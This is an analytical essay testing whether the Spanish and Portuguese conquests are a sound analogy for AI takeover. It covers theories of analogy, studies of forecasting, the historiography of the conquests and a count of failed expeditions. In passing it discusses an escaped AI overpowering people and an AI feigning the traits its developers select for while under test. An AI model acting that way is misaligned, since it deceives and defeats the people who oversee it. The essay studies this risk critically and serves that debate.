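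We can't judge an analogy by counting the likenesses and subtracting the differences, because some likenesses are irrelevant. Bartha gives the example of "has the same colour as" between swans, which works logically like "has the same length as" between lines. In both, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would infer from this that lines of the same length do. According to Bartha, nobody has found an acceptable general rule for inference by analogy, and there is no plausible candidate.

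In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for scientific analogies:

1. The source and the target share some observable properties.
2. In the source, those properties are causally connected to the feature we want to infer.
3. No known difference between the two involves something essential to how the source came to have that feature.

Bartha rejects the first requirement because some good analogies in physics rely only on two systems obeying equations of the same form. He thinks the second is "on the right track" but a little too strict, since a strong correlation is sometimes enough. When Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning, he listed twelve properties lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, without knowing how they were connected to attraction by points. He then asked for an experiment, which is a good way to make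 up for a weak analogy when an experiment is possible.

The philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets might have life because they resemble the Earth. The similarities he noticed are real, but it helps to check them against the Moon.

| | Earth | Mars | Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes around the sun | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the Earth |
| Turns on an axis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is subject to gravity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
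| Has lasting liquid water on its surface | Yes | No | No |
| Has life | Yes | Unknown | None found |

The Moon shares the first three features and appears to be lifeless, so those features aren't enough to produce life. Liquid water is more relevant, because every known living thing needs it. Mars has no lasting surface water today, which counts heavily against life on its surface. But the lakes it had billions of years ago support the idea of past life there far more than the discovery of a third Martian moon would.

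Reid concluded only that life on other planets was "not unreasonable". Bartha distinguishes such arguments, which may be meant to make a conclusion somewhat probable, from those that show only that an idea deserves investigation. Even an argument as modest as Kokotajlo's has to meet something like Hesse's second requirement. Cortés was heavily outnumbered, and an escaped AI might be too, but being outnumbered didn't help Cortés win. The comparison depends on whether an AI could have whatever did help him.

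The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a case where the same system of relations holds among different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. A critic who points out that an AI has no ships or horses therefore also has to show that these played a role in Cortés's conquest that nothing would play for an AI.

### How well analogies forecast

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the analogies that American officials used when they decided to fight in Vietnam. He argued that the Korean War influenced President Johnson's advisers most in 1965. It led them to think that American troops could save South Vietnam from a communist takeover, but that invading the North might bring in China, as had happened in Korea. Khong thinks this helps explain why they chose gradual escalation over both withdrawal and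 a heavier attack.

George Ball, the under secretary of state, was thinking of the French, who had lost to the Vietnamese communists at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. He pointed out that South Korea had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, and that neither was true of South Vietnam. He did not persuade his colleagues. Khong concluded that officials tend to choose analogies for their surface resemblance and then keep them when someone points out the differences.

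Events supported Ball, but he was using an analogy too, and we can't tell from one decision how often analogies mislead. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested how well people predict decisions in conflicts. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight real conflicts. Neither group did much better than guessing. According to *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, an INFORMS press release about this research, the experts were right in 28% of the 68 forecasts they felt sure of and 41% of the 35 they didn't. With so few forecasts the gap could be luck, but it doesn't suggest that confident experts were more accurate.

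Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a more disciplined way of using analogies on eight conflicts:

1. Each expert lists past cases that resemble the new one.
2. The expert rates how similar each case is to the new one.
3. The expert matches the outcome of each case to one of the possible outcomes of the new one.
4. An administrator, not the expert, derives the forecast from these answers.

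Suppose an expert is asked about a strike and lists three earlier strikes. If the two most similar ones ended in compromise, the administrator might forecast a compromise, even if the expert has a hunch that the union will win.

Experts who used their unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, and those who used the structured method were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together didn't improve accuracy. The improvement from the structured method is useful, although experts who used it were still wrong more often than right. The 60% is harder to interpret, because people with that much relevant experience might have made better forecasts by any method.

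Having people act out a conflict in assigned roles may produce better forecasts than structured analogies. According to the INFORMS release, role-playing reduced forecasting error by 47% in an earlier study by Green. Structured analogies reduced error from 68% to 54%, or by about a fifth. If the two figures are comparable, working through how the parties would behave helped more than recalling similar disputes.

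These experiments offer limited support for using the conquests to forecast AI takeover. The eight conflicts were between people, and experts could draw on other human conflicts whose outcomes they knew. The method did best when experts had direct experience of a close analogy, and nobody has such experience for AI takeover. Forecasters could still write down several cases and let someone else work out what those cases imply.

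Even that discipline wouldn't remove bias in choosing the cases. Green and Armstrong also used analogies to forecast the outcome of the alarm about global warming. When the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote a post about that work (2013), a reader who taught their method in forecasting classes complained in a comment that the choice and presentation of analogies could introduce bias. One of their cases was *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. They looked only at the ban on the insecticide DDT, which the reader accepted was probably excessive, and ignored the book's effect on public awareness, which he thought was much larger and mostly good.

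### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Matthew Barnett, one of the readers who had pressed Kokotajlo about disease, argued in 2024 that people who discuss AI risk should largely stop relying on analogies. He had collected examples of writers and researchers comparing advanced AI to a superior alien species, an engineered virus, nuclear weapons and something a sorcerer summons. He said such comparisons give the impression that somebody has a detailed and credible model of how AI will behave, when often nobody does.

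Barnett thinks people use analogies to explain an unfamiliar idea, to give someone a mental picture, or to provide an example from a reference class. He doesn't object to the first two uses as long as nobody treats the analogy as an argument. An example from a reference class can support an argument, but he thinks the support is weak until someone has searched for all the relevant examples, including those that support the opposite conclusion.

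Barnett's main complaint is that people choose analogies selectively. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had mentioned on a podcast the idea that training an AI might be like raising a baby chimpanzee, which can be charming when small and violent when grown. Barnett asked why she hadn't chosen a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows an AI could turn out badly however well we raised it, but he saw no evidence in the comparison that this was likely. He made the same complaint about writers who compare training an AI with human evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who care about other things. He asked why they didn't compare it with how a person learns over a lifetime.

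Barnett then offered his own picture. He expects AI systems to enter human society from the start, trained on human writing, fluent in our languages and designed to do jobs that people want done. People would inspect them, test them and choose among them. Progress would probably be gradual, and regulation would increase as AI affected more of the world. An invading foreign army has none of these features. Barnett presented this as a picture and not an argument, so it can't settle whether advanced AI will be like that.

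One reader replied that the systems in Barnett's picture don't exist yet either. Barnett had called the picture a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but extrapolating also involves a comparison, since it means assuming future systems will resemble present ones in the ways that matter. The reader added that calling a prediction straightforward can hide this comparison, which an analogy at least makes visible.

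Extrapolating from current AI models is also a weak guide to future ones, but it is less weak than comparing them with colonial conquest. Next year's language model will probably have the same makers as this year's and much the same training, so it will have more in common with this year's model than with Cortés. Extrapolation is less reliable for systems far more capable than any we have seen, which are the systems people fear most.

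Demanding a perfect match would be too strict, since it would rule out nearly all of history. The historian Peter Gordon warns in *Why Historical Analogy Matters* (2020) that a past utterly different from the present "has no claim on my knowledge".

Other readers defended analogies as a quick way to find out where two people disagree. One suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining where AI falls between them. He noted that the podcast had partly done this by also discussing the view that AI is a tool like Google Maps. Barnett answered that this was a poor choice of rival because hardly any well-informed optimists think of AI that way. Another reader ranked analogies below models and reference classes as evidence, and said that analogies and reference classes differ in degree. The harder it is for an opponent to produce an equally good rival, the closer an analogy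 comes to being a reference class.

A chimpanzee and a golden retriever can both grow up in a loving human home, so upbringing alone can't explain why the retriever is usually safer. This is largely because people have spent thousands of years breeding the dogs that were easy to live with, and nobody has done this with chimpanzees. Developers also select AI systems for good behaviour, which favours Barnett's comparison with the retriever. But dog breeders could watch many generations grow up, and no dog ever worked out what traits the breeder wanted and pretended to have them. People who fear AI takeover think a sufficiently capable system might do that. They and Barnett can then argue directly about how well selection works on a system that knows when people are testing it, without comparing AI to either animal.

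## Why the Spanish and Portuguese conquests succeeded

An argument based on the conquests needs to explain why they succeeded, and historians don't fully agree on the explanation. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Dyck (2024) criticizes scholars for spending most of the past five centuries on the misleading question of how a few Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. The newer books examine how Spaniards, Africans and large numbers of Indigenous people came to fight on the same side, each group for its own reasons.

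When a reader asked Kokotajlo which three history books had persuaded him to withdraw his caveat about disease, he listed William Prescott's histories of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, the popular history *1493*, and a book about Afonso whose title he had forgotten. Prescott published in the 1840s, and Dyck wants to escape his influence. An old book can still get the events right, but Dyck says that many histories of the conquest of Mexico simply rework Cortés's letters to his king, and Cortés had strong reasons to mislead the king.

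### The story of the white gods

The historian Camilla Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, finds little evidence that anyone seriously believed Cortés was the god Quetzalcoatl, although the Aztecs' supposed mistake is a popular explanation for the conquest. In the popular story, Quetzalcoatl had gone away to the east and promised to return in the year that Cortés landed. Townsend finds no good evidence that the story of the god's return existed before the conquest.

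Cortés never wrote that anyone took him for a god. His chaplain, who had never been to Mexico, was one of the first to make the claim in print, in 1552. The full story, in which Cortés was taken for the god Quetzalcoatl, appeared in the 1560s in the Florentine Codex, a history that a Spanish friar compiled with the help of young Aztec noblemen. The old men they interviewed had probably been warriors in 1520 and wouldn't have known what Moctezuma said to his advisers. The young men's families had included the priests who failed to foresee the invasion, so a story full of omens and prophecies suited them. The story also fits badly with what happened. Cholula, the one city in the empire where Quetzalcoatl was a leading god, was the only city to organize an attack on Cortés during his march to the capital.

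People called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". Townsend points out that the word could also mean a dangerous sorcerer or a person who played a god in a ceremony, and that the Aztecs had no ready name for strangers from no known city. Cortés made a joke of the name by sending some local chiefs an old musketeer who was lame, scarred and blind in one eye, and the chiefs told other towns that they were bringing a *teotl* to kill the Aztecs. Kokotajlo also rejects the story that the Spaniards were taken for gods, so his argument doesn't depend on it.

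### When did Cortés take Moctezuma hostage?

Cortés reported that Moctezuma welcomed him to Tenochtitlan in November 1519 and soon agreed to serve the Spanish king. Cortés said he then took Moctezuma prisoner and ruled the empire through him for more than five months. If this account is true, capturing the ruler gave about 500 men control of the empire.

Townsend doesn't believe it. The Spaniards were living in a city of a quarter of a million people and depended on their hosts for every meal. Cortés sent no news of his triumph during those months, although he had men who could build ships. The conquistadors' accounts also disagree with each other. Cortés wrote that he saw no human sacrifices in the city, but Bernal Díaz, one of his soldiers, remembered that Moctezuma sacrificed people every day and that Cortés couldn't persuade him to stop.

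Cortés had a legal motive for inventing an early surrender. The king could annex only territory that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war. If Moctezuma had already sworn loyalty, the later uprising was a rebellion, and Cortés could justify crushing it. Townsend accepts that Cortés put Moctezuma in irons, but she dates the arrest to April 1520, when the larger Spanish force arrived to seize Cortés and he had little left to lose. According to one early history, Moctezuma spent eighty days in captivity, which fits that date.

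If she is right, the kidnapping in Mexico was a desperate measure that gave Cortés a few weeks before the Aztecs drove him out of the city. Kidnapping the ruler worked much better in Peru. Atahualpa's soldiers seem to have held back for fear of getting him killed, and his subjects obeyed the orders he gave as a prisoner. Historians have fewer sources to check this account against. R. Alan Covey, whose book on the fall of the Incas Dyck reviews, notes that few people at the time recorded the last days of Inca rule, and that most of the printed accounts came from Spaniards who hadn't taken part.

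### Epidemic disease

Barnett and other readers told Kokotajlo that he had left out the main cause, disease. Disease certainly killed far more people than the conquistadors did. In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) combined 119 regional estimates and concluded that about 60 million people lived in the Americas in 1492 and about 6 million in 1600. They attribute most of the deaths to epidemics, which war, slavery and famine made worse.

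To judge what disease did for Cortés and Pizarro, we need to know when people died. These are some of the largest epidemics that Koch and colleagues list:

| Epidemic | Estimated share killed | Stage of the conquest |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1520 (smallpox) | 30–50% | After Cortés first entered Tenochtitlan, before the final siege |
| Inca lands, late 1520s (smallpox) | 30–50% | A few years before Pizarro's invasion of 1532 |
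| Mexico, 1545–48 (*cocoliztli*) | 80% | 24 years after Tenochtitlan fell |
| Inca lands, 1585–91 (smallpox and measles) | 30–60% | After the Spaniards had subdued the whole region |

*Cocoliztli* is the Aztecs' own word for a pestilence, and another outbreak devastated Mexico in 1576.

Mexico's population did not fall by nearly 90% until the 1560s. When Cortés fought there in 1521, it had fallen by somewhere between a third and a half. Suppose that Mexico had 20 million people in 1519, a common estimate, although published figures run from under 3 million to over 52 million. If smallpox killed 40% of them in 1520, 12 million were left, and if the epidemic of the 1540s killed 80% of those, 2.4 million were left. This calculation ignores births and all other deaths, but the result is close to the 2.7 million that historians estimate for central Mexico from a census in 1568.

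Both sides of the dispute began with estimates of population loss that were too high. Barnett cited a loss of 60% to 90% for the Incas, and Kokotajlo accepted 90% for the sake of argument before noticing that about half was closer. Societies have survived the catastrophe of losing half their population. Koch and colleagues give the same range, 30% to 50%, for the Black Death in Europe.

Kokotajlo suggested using the Black Death as a test. He predicted that small bands of outsiders had mostly not used the plague to take over large regions, and said that if they had, he would count this as good evidence for Barnett. The test isn't very fair, because Europe in the 1340s had no newcomers who were both immune to the plague and armed with weapons Europeans had never seen, so we can't tell what such people would have achieved.

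Barnett used Africa as another test. Europeans conquered little of it before the late nineteenth century, and he thought this was because Africans, unlike Indigenous Americans, had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. But Europeans in Africa also died of malaria until they had quinine. Kokotajlo replied that if malaria kept them out, Africa gives no reason to think their weapons and experience would not have been enough. He seems to be right. Africans resisted the diseases that killed Indigenous Americans, and the invaders caught diseases they had rarely met in the Americas, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either difference.

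An epidemic can also change a war by killing leaders. Barnett, following Jared Diamond, points out that smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his chosen heir in about 1526, which led to the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor during the war, but it also killed leaders in Tlaxcala, Cortés's main ally. Townsend suggests that disease weakened both armies and so may not have decided the outcome.

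That argument is reasonable for the siege, in which nearly everyone on both sides was Indigenous, but weaker for explaining who ruled afterwards. Barnett noted that Cortés's allies also died in great numbers and that only the Spaniards prospered. Each new epidemic left every local people, including those that had been on the winning side, with fewer soldiers to resist the Spaniards.

After reading Prescott, Kokotajlo judged that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly more than 50%. His main reason was that Cortés had already ruled all of Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived, but Cortés never did if Townsend is right about the date of Moctezuma's arrest. Kokotajlo's better argument is that Cortés made his most important alliance, with the Tlaxcalans, in 1519, the year before the epidemic, so smallpox can't be why they joined him.

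### Allies with their own war to win

Historians agree most firmly about the importance of the allies. Cortés wrote that the people of Tenochtitlan fled when they saw how many allies he had, although he added that they wouldn't have feared those allies without the Spaniards. Stefan Rinke, another of the historians Dyck reviews, treats the fall of the city as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region. In his account, groups such as the Totonacs and the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards because the Spaniards were useful against the Aztecs, and life improved for some of them for a while.

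The Tlaxcalans were old enemies of the Aztecs, but they fought Cortés before they joined him. Townsend thinks he frightened them into the alliance. Cortés himself reported burning more than ten of their villages, including one with over 3,000 houses. The Tlaxcalans already had one powerful enemy and couldn't risk making another. Fear of the Spaniards explains why they made peace, and their old hostility to the Aztecs helps explain why they then marched on Tenochtitlan.

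We don't know how many Tlaxcalans marched with Cortés. Kokotajlo's figure of 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors at the final siege comes from Wikipedia and includes all of Cortés's local allies. Townsend gives a smaller but more informative figure, that at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans died, along with 400 to 600 Spaniards, when the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan in 1520.

A reader of Kokotajlo's talk quoted Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) to show that the Spanish relied on native allies outside Mexico too. Restall calls the search for such allies a standard procedure of Spanish conquest. When Pedro de Alvarado invaded highland Guatemala in 1524, he brought thousands of warriors from central Mexico and expected to find another local rivalry to exploit. The region's two strongest Maya peoples, the Cakchiquel and the Quiché, had already sent ambassadors to the Spaniards in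 Mexico City. When the Inca ruler Manco besieged Pizarro's men in Cuzco in 1536, the Spaniards had fewer than 1,000 Andean allies at first and more than 4,000 after two of Manco's brothers changed sides. Restall thinks the siege would probably have wiped out the Spaniards without these allies.

According to Dyck, Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because in many cases local leaders recruited the Spaniards rather than the reverse. This helps answer Kokotajlo's question of why no local ruler had used the Spaniards against each other. Many rulers were using the Spaniards against their own neighbours, and in 1521 the Tlaxcalans had good reason to think this had worked. Kokotajlo has also withdrawn his claim that the Spaniards broke their treaties with these allies, saying he is no longer sure it is true. The Tlaxcalans kept a favoured status under Spanish rule.

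### Steel, horses and ships

Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed without allies. But she thinks they kept those allies because of their technology, which she takes to include ships, navigation and printing as well as weapons. The Tlaxcalans had seen that they couldn't protect their villages from men on horseback, and understood that more horsemen could come across the sea.

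As an example of what the equipment could do, she cites Cortés's second campaign against Tenochtitlan, in which he fought numerous battles over several weeks before losing his first Spaniard. Aztec archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spaniard could fire his gun, but metal armour stopped most of their arrows. Three horses could turn a losing fight into a rout of the enemy, and a few riders could raid a market and bring back food. For the siege, the Spaniards built sailing ships on the lake around the city and sank the defenders' canoes with them. Cortés called these ships the key to the war.

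The Spaniards' advantage depended heavily on the terrain. Horses were of little use in the city and on its narrow causeways, and at least twice the Aztecs ambushed and killed more than forty Spaniards in a gorge. From his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses first among the weapons, followed by steel armour, steel blades and guns, though he thought the ships on the lake might deserve a higher place than he gave them. Townsend seems to rate the armour more highly than he does. Another reader quoted a military historian who considered the Spanish advantage much greater than Kokotajlo had, and who thought a Roman army would have had many of the same advantages over the Aztecs if it could have reached them.

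Several of the historians in Dyck's review distrust explanations of this kind. Restall questions accounts that assume European societies were superior, in technology or anything else. Covey calls the continuing emphasis on Spanish advantages "an uncomfortable legacy" of nineteenth-century writers who believed in racial superiority. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the explanation, but those writers could still have been right that horses gave the Spanish an advantage. Townsend shares the concern, and responds that having better equipment didn't make Europeans more intelligent. Following Diamond, she argues that people in Eurasia had wheat and peas to domesticate, while Mexicans needed thousands of years to breed maize from a wild grass with tiny ears. Eurasians therefore took up full-time farming earlier and had longer to develop metalworking and ships.

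She adds that Cortés, or some expedition soon after his, was bound to win. Rinke's view is consistent with this, since he considers Cortés a "typical representative" of the minor Spanish gentry who went to the Americas to make their fortunes. Neither explanation requires an exceptional commander. But if several Spanish expeditions could have failed before one succeeded, the conquest could have been inevitable in the long run even if Cortés himself was lucky.

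If Townsend is right that the Spaniards needed both their allies and their technology to win, there is no good way to say which mattered more. Allies made up nearly all of Cortés's army, but it would be wrong to give them nearly all of the credit for that reason, or to give the Spaniards all of it for bringing the horses.

### Experience of earlier conquests

Kokotajlo also attributed the conquests to cunning, which he thought the conquistadors had learned from earlier conquests. There is some evidence for this. Restall describes a set of routines that the Spaniards carried from one place to the next, and Cortés brought 200 Indigenous Cubans to Mexico. Kokotajlo found that Pizarro had consulted Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing about what had happened to the Aztecs. Atahualpa let Pizarro's men through his defences and came to meet them with unarmed followers, which he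 might not have done if he had heard about Moctezuma's fate.

The evidence from Mexico is more mixed. When Kokotajlo checked his predictions against Prescott, he concluded that the Aztecs had understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs, and had learned about cannon and cavalry by losing battles. But he marked his prediction about diplomatic cunning "unclear". The Aztecs had made mistakes, though he couldn't say how unreasonable these were, and their scouts had kept them very well informed about Cortés from the time he landed. Kokotajlo later said that the original post had held up very well, which suggests a stronger result than this.

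### Portuguese ports in the Indian Ocean

Afonso's campaign involved neither plague nor civil war, which Kokotajlo takes as a sign that disease wasn't essential to conquest in America either. The Portuguese brought no new disease to people who had traded with the rest of Eurasia for centuries.

The Portuguese succeeded for some of the same reasons. Afonso found allies by exploiting local conflicts, and the Portuguese were practised at taking ports. Their technological advantage was mainly at sea. The military historian whom the reader quoted says they gained control of trade through a system of passes, called *cartazes*, which worked only because no local warship could beat theirs. Another reader suggested that Portuguese ships could sail against the monsoon winds, while local fleets waited half the year for the wind to change. Kokotajlo was unsure about this because he had read that Mediterranean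 sailors had used the same kind of sail for centuries, and he wondered why nobody had copied it sooner.

Barnett objected that Afonso took trading ports, not civilizations. Kokotajlo replied that Malacca was itself a city-state, with far more people and soldiers than Afonso had. A port is easier to hold than a country if you control the sea, which is part of the reason the Portuguese wanted ports.

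The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that Europeans in Asia had limited power at this time, and had it only because much stronger local rulers allowed it. The great Asian empires cared mainly about land and could usually tolerate foreigners who kept to the coast. One of Kokotajlo's readers had asked him whether these empires used all their might to recover the ports or wrote them off as small losses. If Sharman is right, most of them wrote the ports off, and Afonso never had to defeat the empires whose size makes his success look surprising.

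The Portuguese case shows that a small, well-equipped force could win battles and seize cities without help from disease. But the Portuguese didn't bring down a large inland empire, so their case doesn't show that such a force could. Kokotajlo pointed out that Europeans later conquered India, but as Barnett replied, they did so centuries afterwards with a much larger technological advantage.

### Taking a capital and ruling a country

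Tenochtitlan fell only two years after Cortés landed, and Pizarro's men entered Cuzco only a year after they invaded, but the conquests continued long afterwards. Restall counts the idea that they were complete among his seven myths, and in his view conquest was still going on at the end of the sixteenth century. The last Inca rulers held out until 1572. The Spaniards never controlled all of Yucatán in this period, and the last independent Maya kingdom, in what is now Guatemala, survived until 1697.

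In the first years, the Spaniards often ruled more in name than in practice. Few of them spoke the local languages, so they left local nobles in place and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. The Aztecs had themselves conquered much of their empire, and the peoples they had conquered now paid tribute to the Spaniards instead. Indigenous soldiers also carried out much of the later conquest. David Carballo, an archaeologist whose book Dyck reviews, describes expeditions in which several peoples set out together from the former Aztec capital.

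One of Kokotajlo's readers concluded that the Spaniards hadn't really conquered anyone by 1521, and that saying they had meant accepting Spanish propaganda. Kokotajlo answered that people have been conquered once they no longer have a realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take another century to arrive. This definition is sensible, but it is hard to say when that chance disappeared. Manco nearly retook Cuzco in 1536. In central Mexico, the Spaniards might have had much more trouble keeping power if the epidemic of 1545 hadn't killed most of the people who could have rebelled.

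So the causes of the first victories differed somewhat from the causes of lasting rule. The weights in this table are rough judgements based on the evidence above, and "agreement" is how far historians accept that the cause helped decide the outcome.

| Cause | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean ports | Agreement among historians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic disease | None in the alliances of 1519, large from 1520, very large for lasting rule | Large, partly through the war of succession | None | Strong on the scale of the deaths, weak on whether they decided the first victories |
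| Local allies and rivalries | Essential | Essential by the siege of 1536 | Large | Strong |
| Steel and horses | Large, above all on open ground | Large | Moderate for armour, little for horses | Divided: Townsend thinks technology was decisive, Restall and Covey distrust such explanations |
| Ships | Large, on the lake and as a link to Spain | Small in battle | Essential | Fairly strong for the ports |
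| Guns and cannon | Small to moderate | Small | Moderate, though enemies had them too | Fairly strong that handguns did little in the Americas |
| Experience of earlier conquests | Moderate | Moderate to large | Moderate | Strong that the Spaniards had routines, weak on how much these helped |
| Taking the ruler hostage | Small if the arrest came in April 1520, large if Cortés told the truth | Large | None | Strong for Peru, disputed for Mexico |
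| Belief that the invaders were gods | Little or none | None | None | Specialists mostly reject it |

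## Which encounters to count

Kokotajlo's three conquests can't supply a base rate, because he chose them for having succeeded. A base rate would also require counting the encounters that ended differently. He never attempted such a count, but he answered the charge of cherry-picking, partly by saying that there were few failures to leave out.

### Failed expeditions

Kokotajlo writes that dozens of other conquerors from the same region followed the three he discusses and also did very well. He denies that there were only a handful of victories among many failures. He says that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas, and that there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed.

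When an audience member at his talk asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died "of starvation or something". He said this had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. He thought there had probably been failed attempts to conquer India before anyone succeeded.

Two of the failed expeditions had leaders with close links to the successful ones. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the Spanish force that Cortés defeated in 1520, landed in Florida in 1528 and took about 300 men inland to look for a rich kingdom. They met the Apalachee, who had no steel, guns or horses but harassed them until they left. Only four of the 300 reached Mexico, eight years later.

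Hernando de Soto had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru. He landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men and more than 200 horses, and he took chiefs hostage as Pizarro had taken Atahualpa. He won most of his battles but found no gold, and he couldn't replace the men and horses he lost. He died in 1542, and about half his men reached Mexico the next year.

Kokotajlo could reply that these men never found an empire, so their failures don't show that a small force would have lost to one. That is reasonable for Narváez but less convincing for Soto, who fought several large chiefdoms. Soto had steel, horses and first-hand experience of Pizarro's methods, which is most of what Kokotajlo credits for the conquest of Peru.

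Afonso de Albuquerque, the commander in Kokotajlo's third case, also had serious failures. In January 1510 he and another commander, Fernando Coutinho, attacked Calicut, the strongest opponent of the Portuguese on India's west coast. According to *Transactions of the Portuguese in India*, an old history based on the chronicles, about 1,600 Portuguese landed with 600 local allies (a Portuguese report translated in *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman* puts the force at 2,000 men). Coutinho marched to the ruler's palace, where his men broke ranks to loot it. The defenders returned with reinforcements and killed Coutinho. A dart hit Albuquerque in the throat and a stone hit him on the head, and his men carried him unconscious to the shore. EBSCO's *Afonso de Albuquerque* says he destroyed part of the city but couldn't seize control of it.

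In March 1513 Albuquerque attacked Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea. Wikipedia's *Siege of Aden* puts his force at 1,700 Portuguese and 800 soldiers from India's Malabar coast, and his losses at 100 or 200 dead. One of the Portuguese later wrote, in an account included in *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman*, that rotten ladders had collapsed under the men climbing them and that the troops had retreated in disorder. According to Stephens, in *Rulers of India*, the king mainly wanted to close the Red Sea route to trade, and had ordered Albuquerque to occupy the city. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque completed the plan to seize the region's key ports by 1513, but he failed that year to take Aden, one of the most important.

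Even the capture of Goa, one of Albuquerque's greatest successes, nearly failed. The city surrendered to him in February 1510, but a much larger army drove him out a few months later. Stephens describes Albuquerque's fleet blockaded in the harbour, with the men starving or deserting and the captains close to mutiny. Fourteen ships and 1,500 men arrived from Portugal that year, and Albuquerque retook the city in November. Without these reinforcements, Goa might count as a failure, like Calicut and Aden.

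The Portuguese failed in another rich sea, the South China Sea. In 1521 and 1522, Ming fleets drove Portuguese ships away from the coast near Canton, although the Portuguese had better cannon, which the Chinese then copied. When the Portuguese settled at Macau in the 1550s, they did so with Chinese permission and paid rent.

One genuine success is still enough for Kokotajlo's main claim, but the failures weaken his suggestion that the successes were typical of such attempts.

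### Encounters that ended in other ways

The Mapuche of southern Chile fought the Spaniards from around 1550. They began without steel, guns or horses, but they captured horses and became skilled riders. Unlike the Incas, they had no emperor for the Spaniards to capture. They killed two Spanish governors, and after a rising in 1598 they destroyed or emptied every Spanish town on the mainland south of the Biobío River. Spain accepted the river as a frontier in 1641, and the Mapuche stayed independent until the Chilean army finished conquering them in 1883.

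Norse settlers from Greenland reached North America around the year 1000 with iron weapons, which the people they met there didn't have. According to sagas that Icelanders wrote down more than two centuries later, the settlers gave up after a few years because there were too few of them to live safely among hostile neighbours. Iron weapons gave the Norse an advantage, but they had no guns or warhorses, and the weak colony in Greenland couldn't send many reinforcements.

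Ethiopia had almost closed the technology gap by 1896, when an Italian army of about 17,000 invaded. Emperor Menelik met it at Adwa with around 100,000 men, many of them carrying modern rifles he had bought from Europeans, and destroyed it in a day. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country until 1941.

Two Asian states kept their independence by making concessions. After Commodore Perry's visits, Japan signed unequal treaties with several Western powers, industrialized under the Meiji government, and ended the last of the unequal terms by 1911. Siam (now Thailand) lost a brief conflict with France in 1893, when French gunboats forced their way upriver to Bangkok. It gave up what is now Laos, and by 1909 it had ceded more territory to France and Britain, but neither power took over the rest of the country.

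British settlers took most of the land in both New Zealand and Tasmania, but the Māori fared much better than Aboriginal Tasmanians. The Māori had bought muskets and built fortifications before Britain claimed sovereignty in 1840. They lost the wars of the next three decades and most of their land, but survived as a people with some legal rights. In Tasmania, where the British settled in 1803, the Aboriginal population fell from several thousand to 47 people in government settlements by 1847. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* suggests several reasons why the Māori did better than Aboriginal Australians. They had more soldiers, had chiefs the British could negotiate with, and made fighting visibly expensive. Britain also colonized New Zealand about fifty years after Australia, and by then the treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become an embarrassment. The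 post is a layperson's reading, but its point about timing is important. The British were much the same people in both places, and the technology gap doesn't explain a change in what they were willing to do.

Perhaps the widest gap in military technology is between the Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Bay of Bengal and fight with bows and spears, and India, which has a modern navy. A British officer kidnapped six Sentinelese in 1880, and two died. The islanders have mostly driven visitors away since, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary. They still govern themselves because India forbids anyone to land and because nobody powerful wants the island enough to take it.

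### Three counts of the same cases

The table below puts these encounters together with the conquests of Mexico, Peru and Malacca (the last stands for Albuquerque's successes). It uses three definitions of a bad outcome:

- **Defeat:** the newcomers won the fighting and didn't have to leave.
- **Loss of self-rule:** the newcomers, or whoever succeeded them, governed most of the people a hundred years later.
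- **Disappearance:** the people no longer exist as a people.

| People and newcomers | Date | Defeat | Loss of self-rule | Disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Americans and the Norse | c. 1000 | No | No | No |
| Calicut and Portugal | 1510 | No | No | No |
| Malacca and Portugal | 1511 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Aden and Portugal | 1513 | No | No | No |
| Aztecs and Cortés | 1519 | Yes | Yes | No |
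| Ming China and Portugal | 1521 | No | No | No |
| Apalachee and Narváez | 1528 | No | No | No |
| Incas and Pizarro | 1532 | Yes | Yes | No |
| South-eastern chiefdoms and Soto | 1539 | No | No | No |
| Mapuche and Spain | c. 1550 | No | No | No |
| Tasmanians and Britain | 1803 | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Māori and Britain | 1840 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan and the United States | 1853 | No | No | No |
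| Sentinelese and Britain, then India | 1880 | No | No | No |
| Siam and France | 1893 | Yes | No | No |
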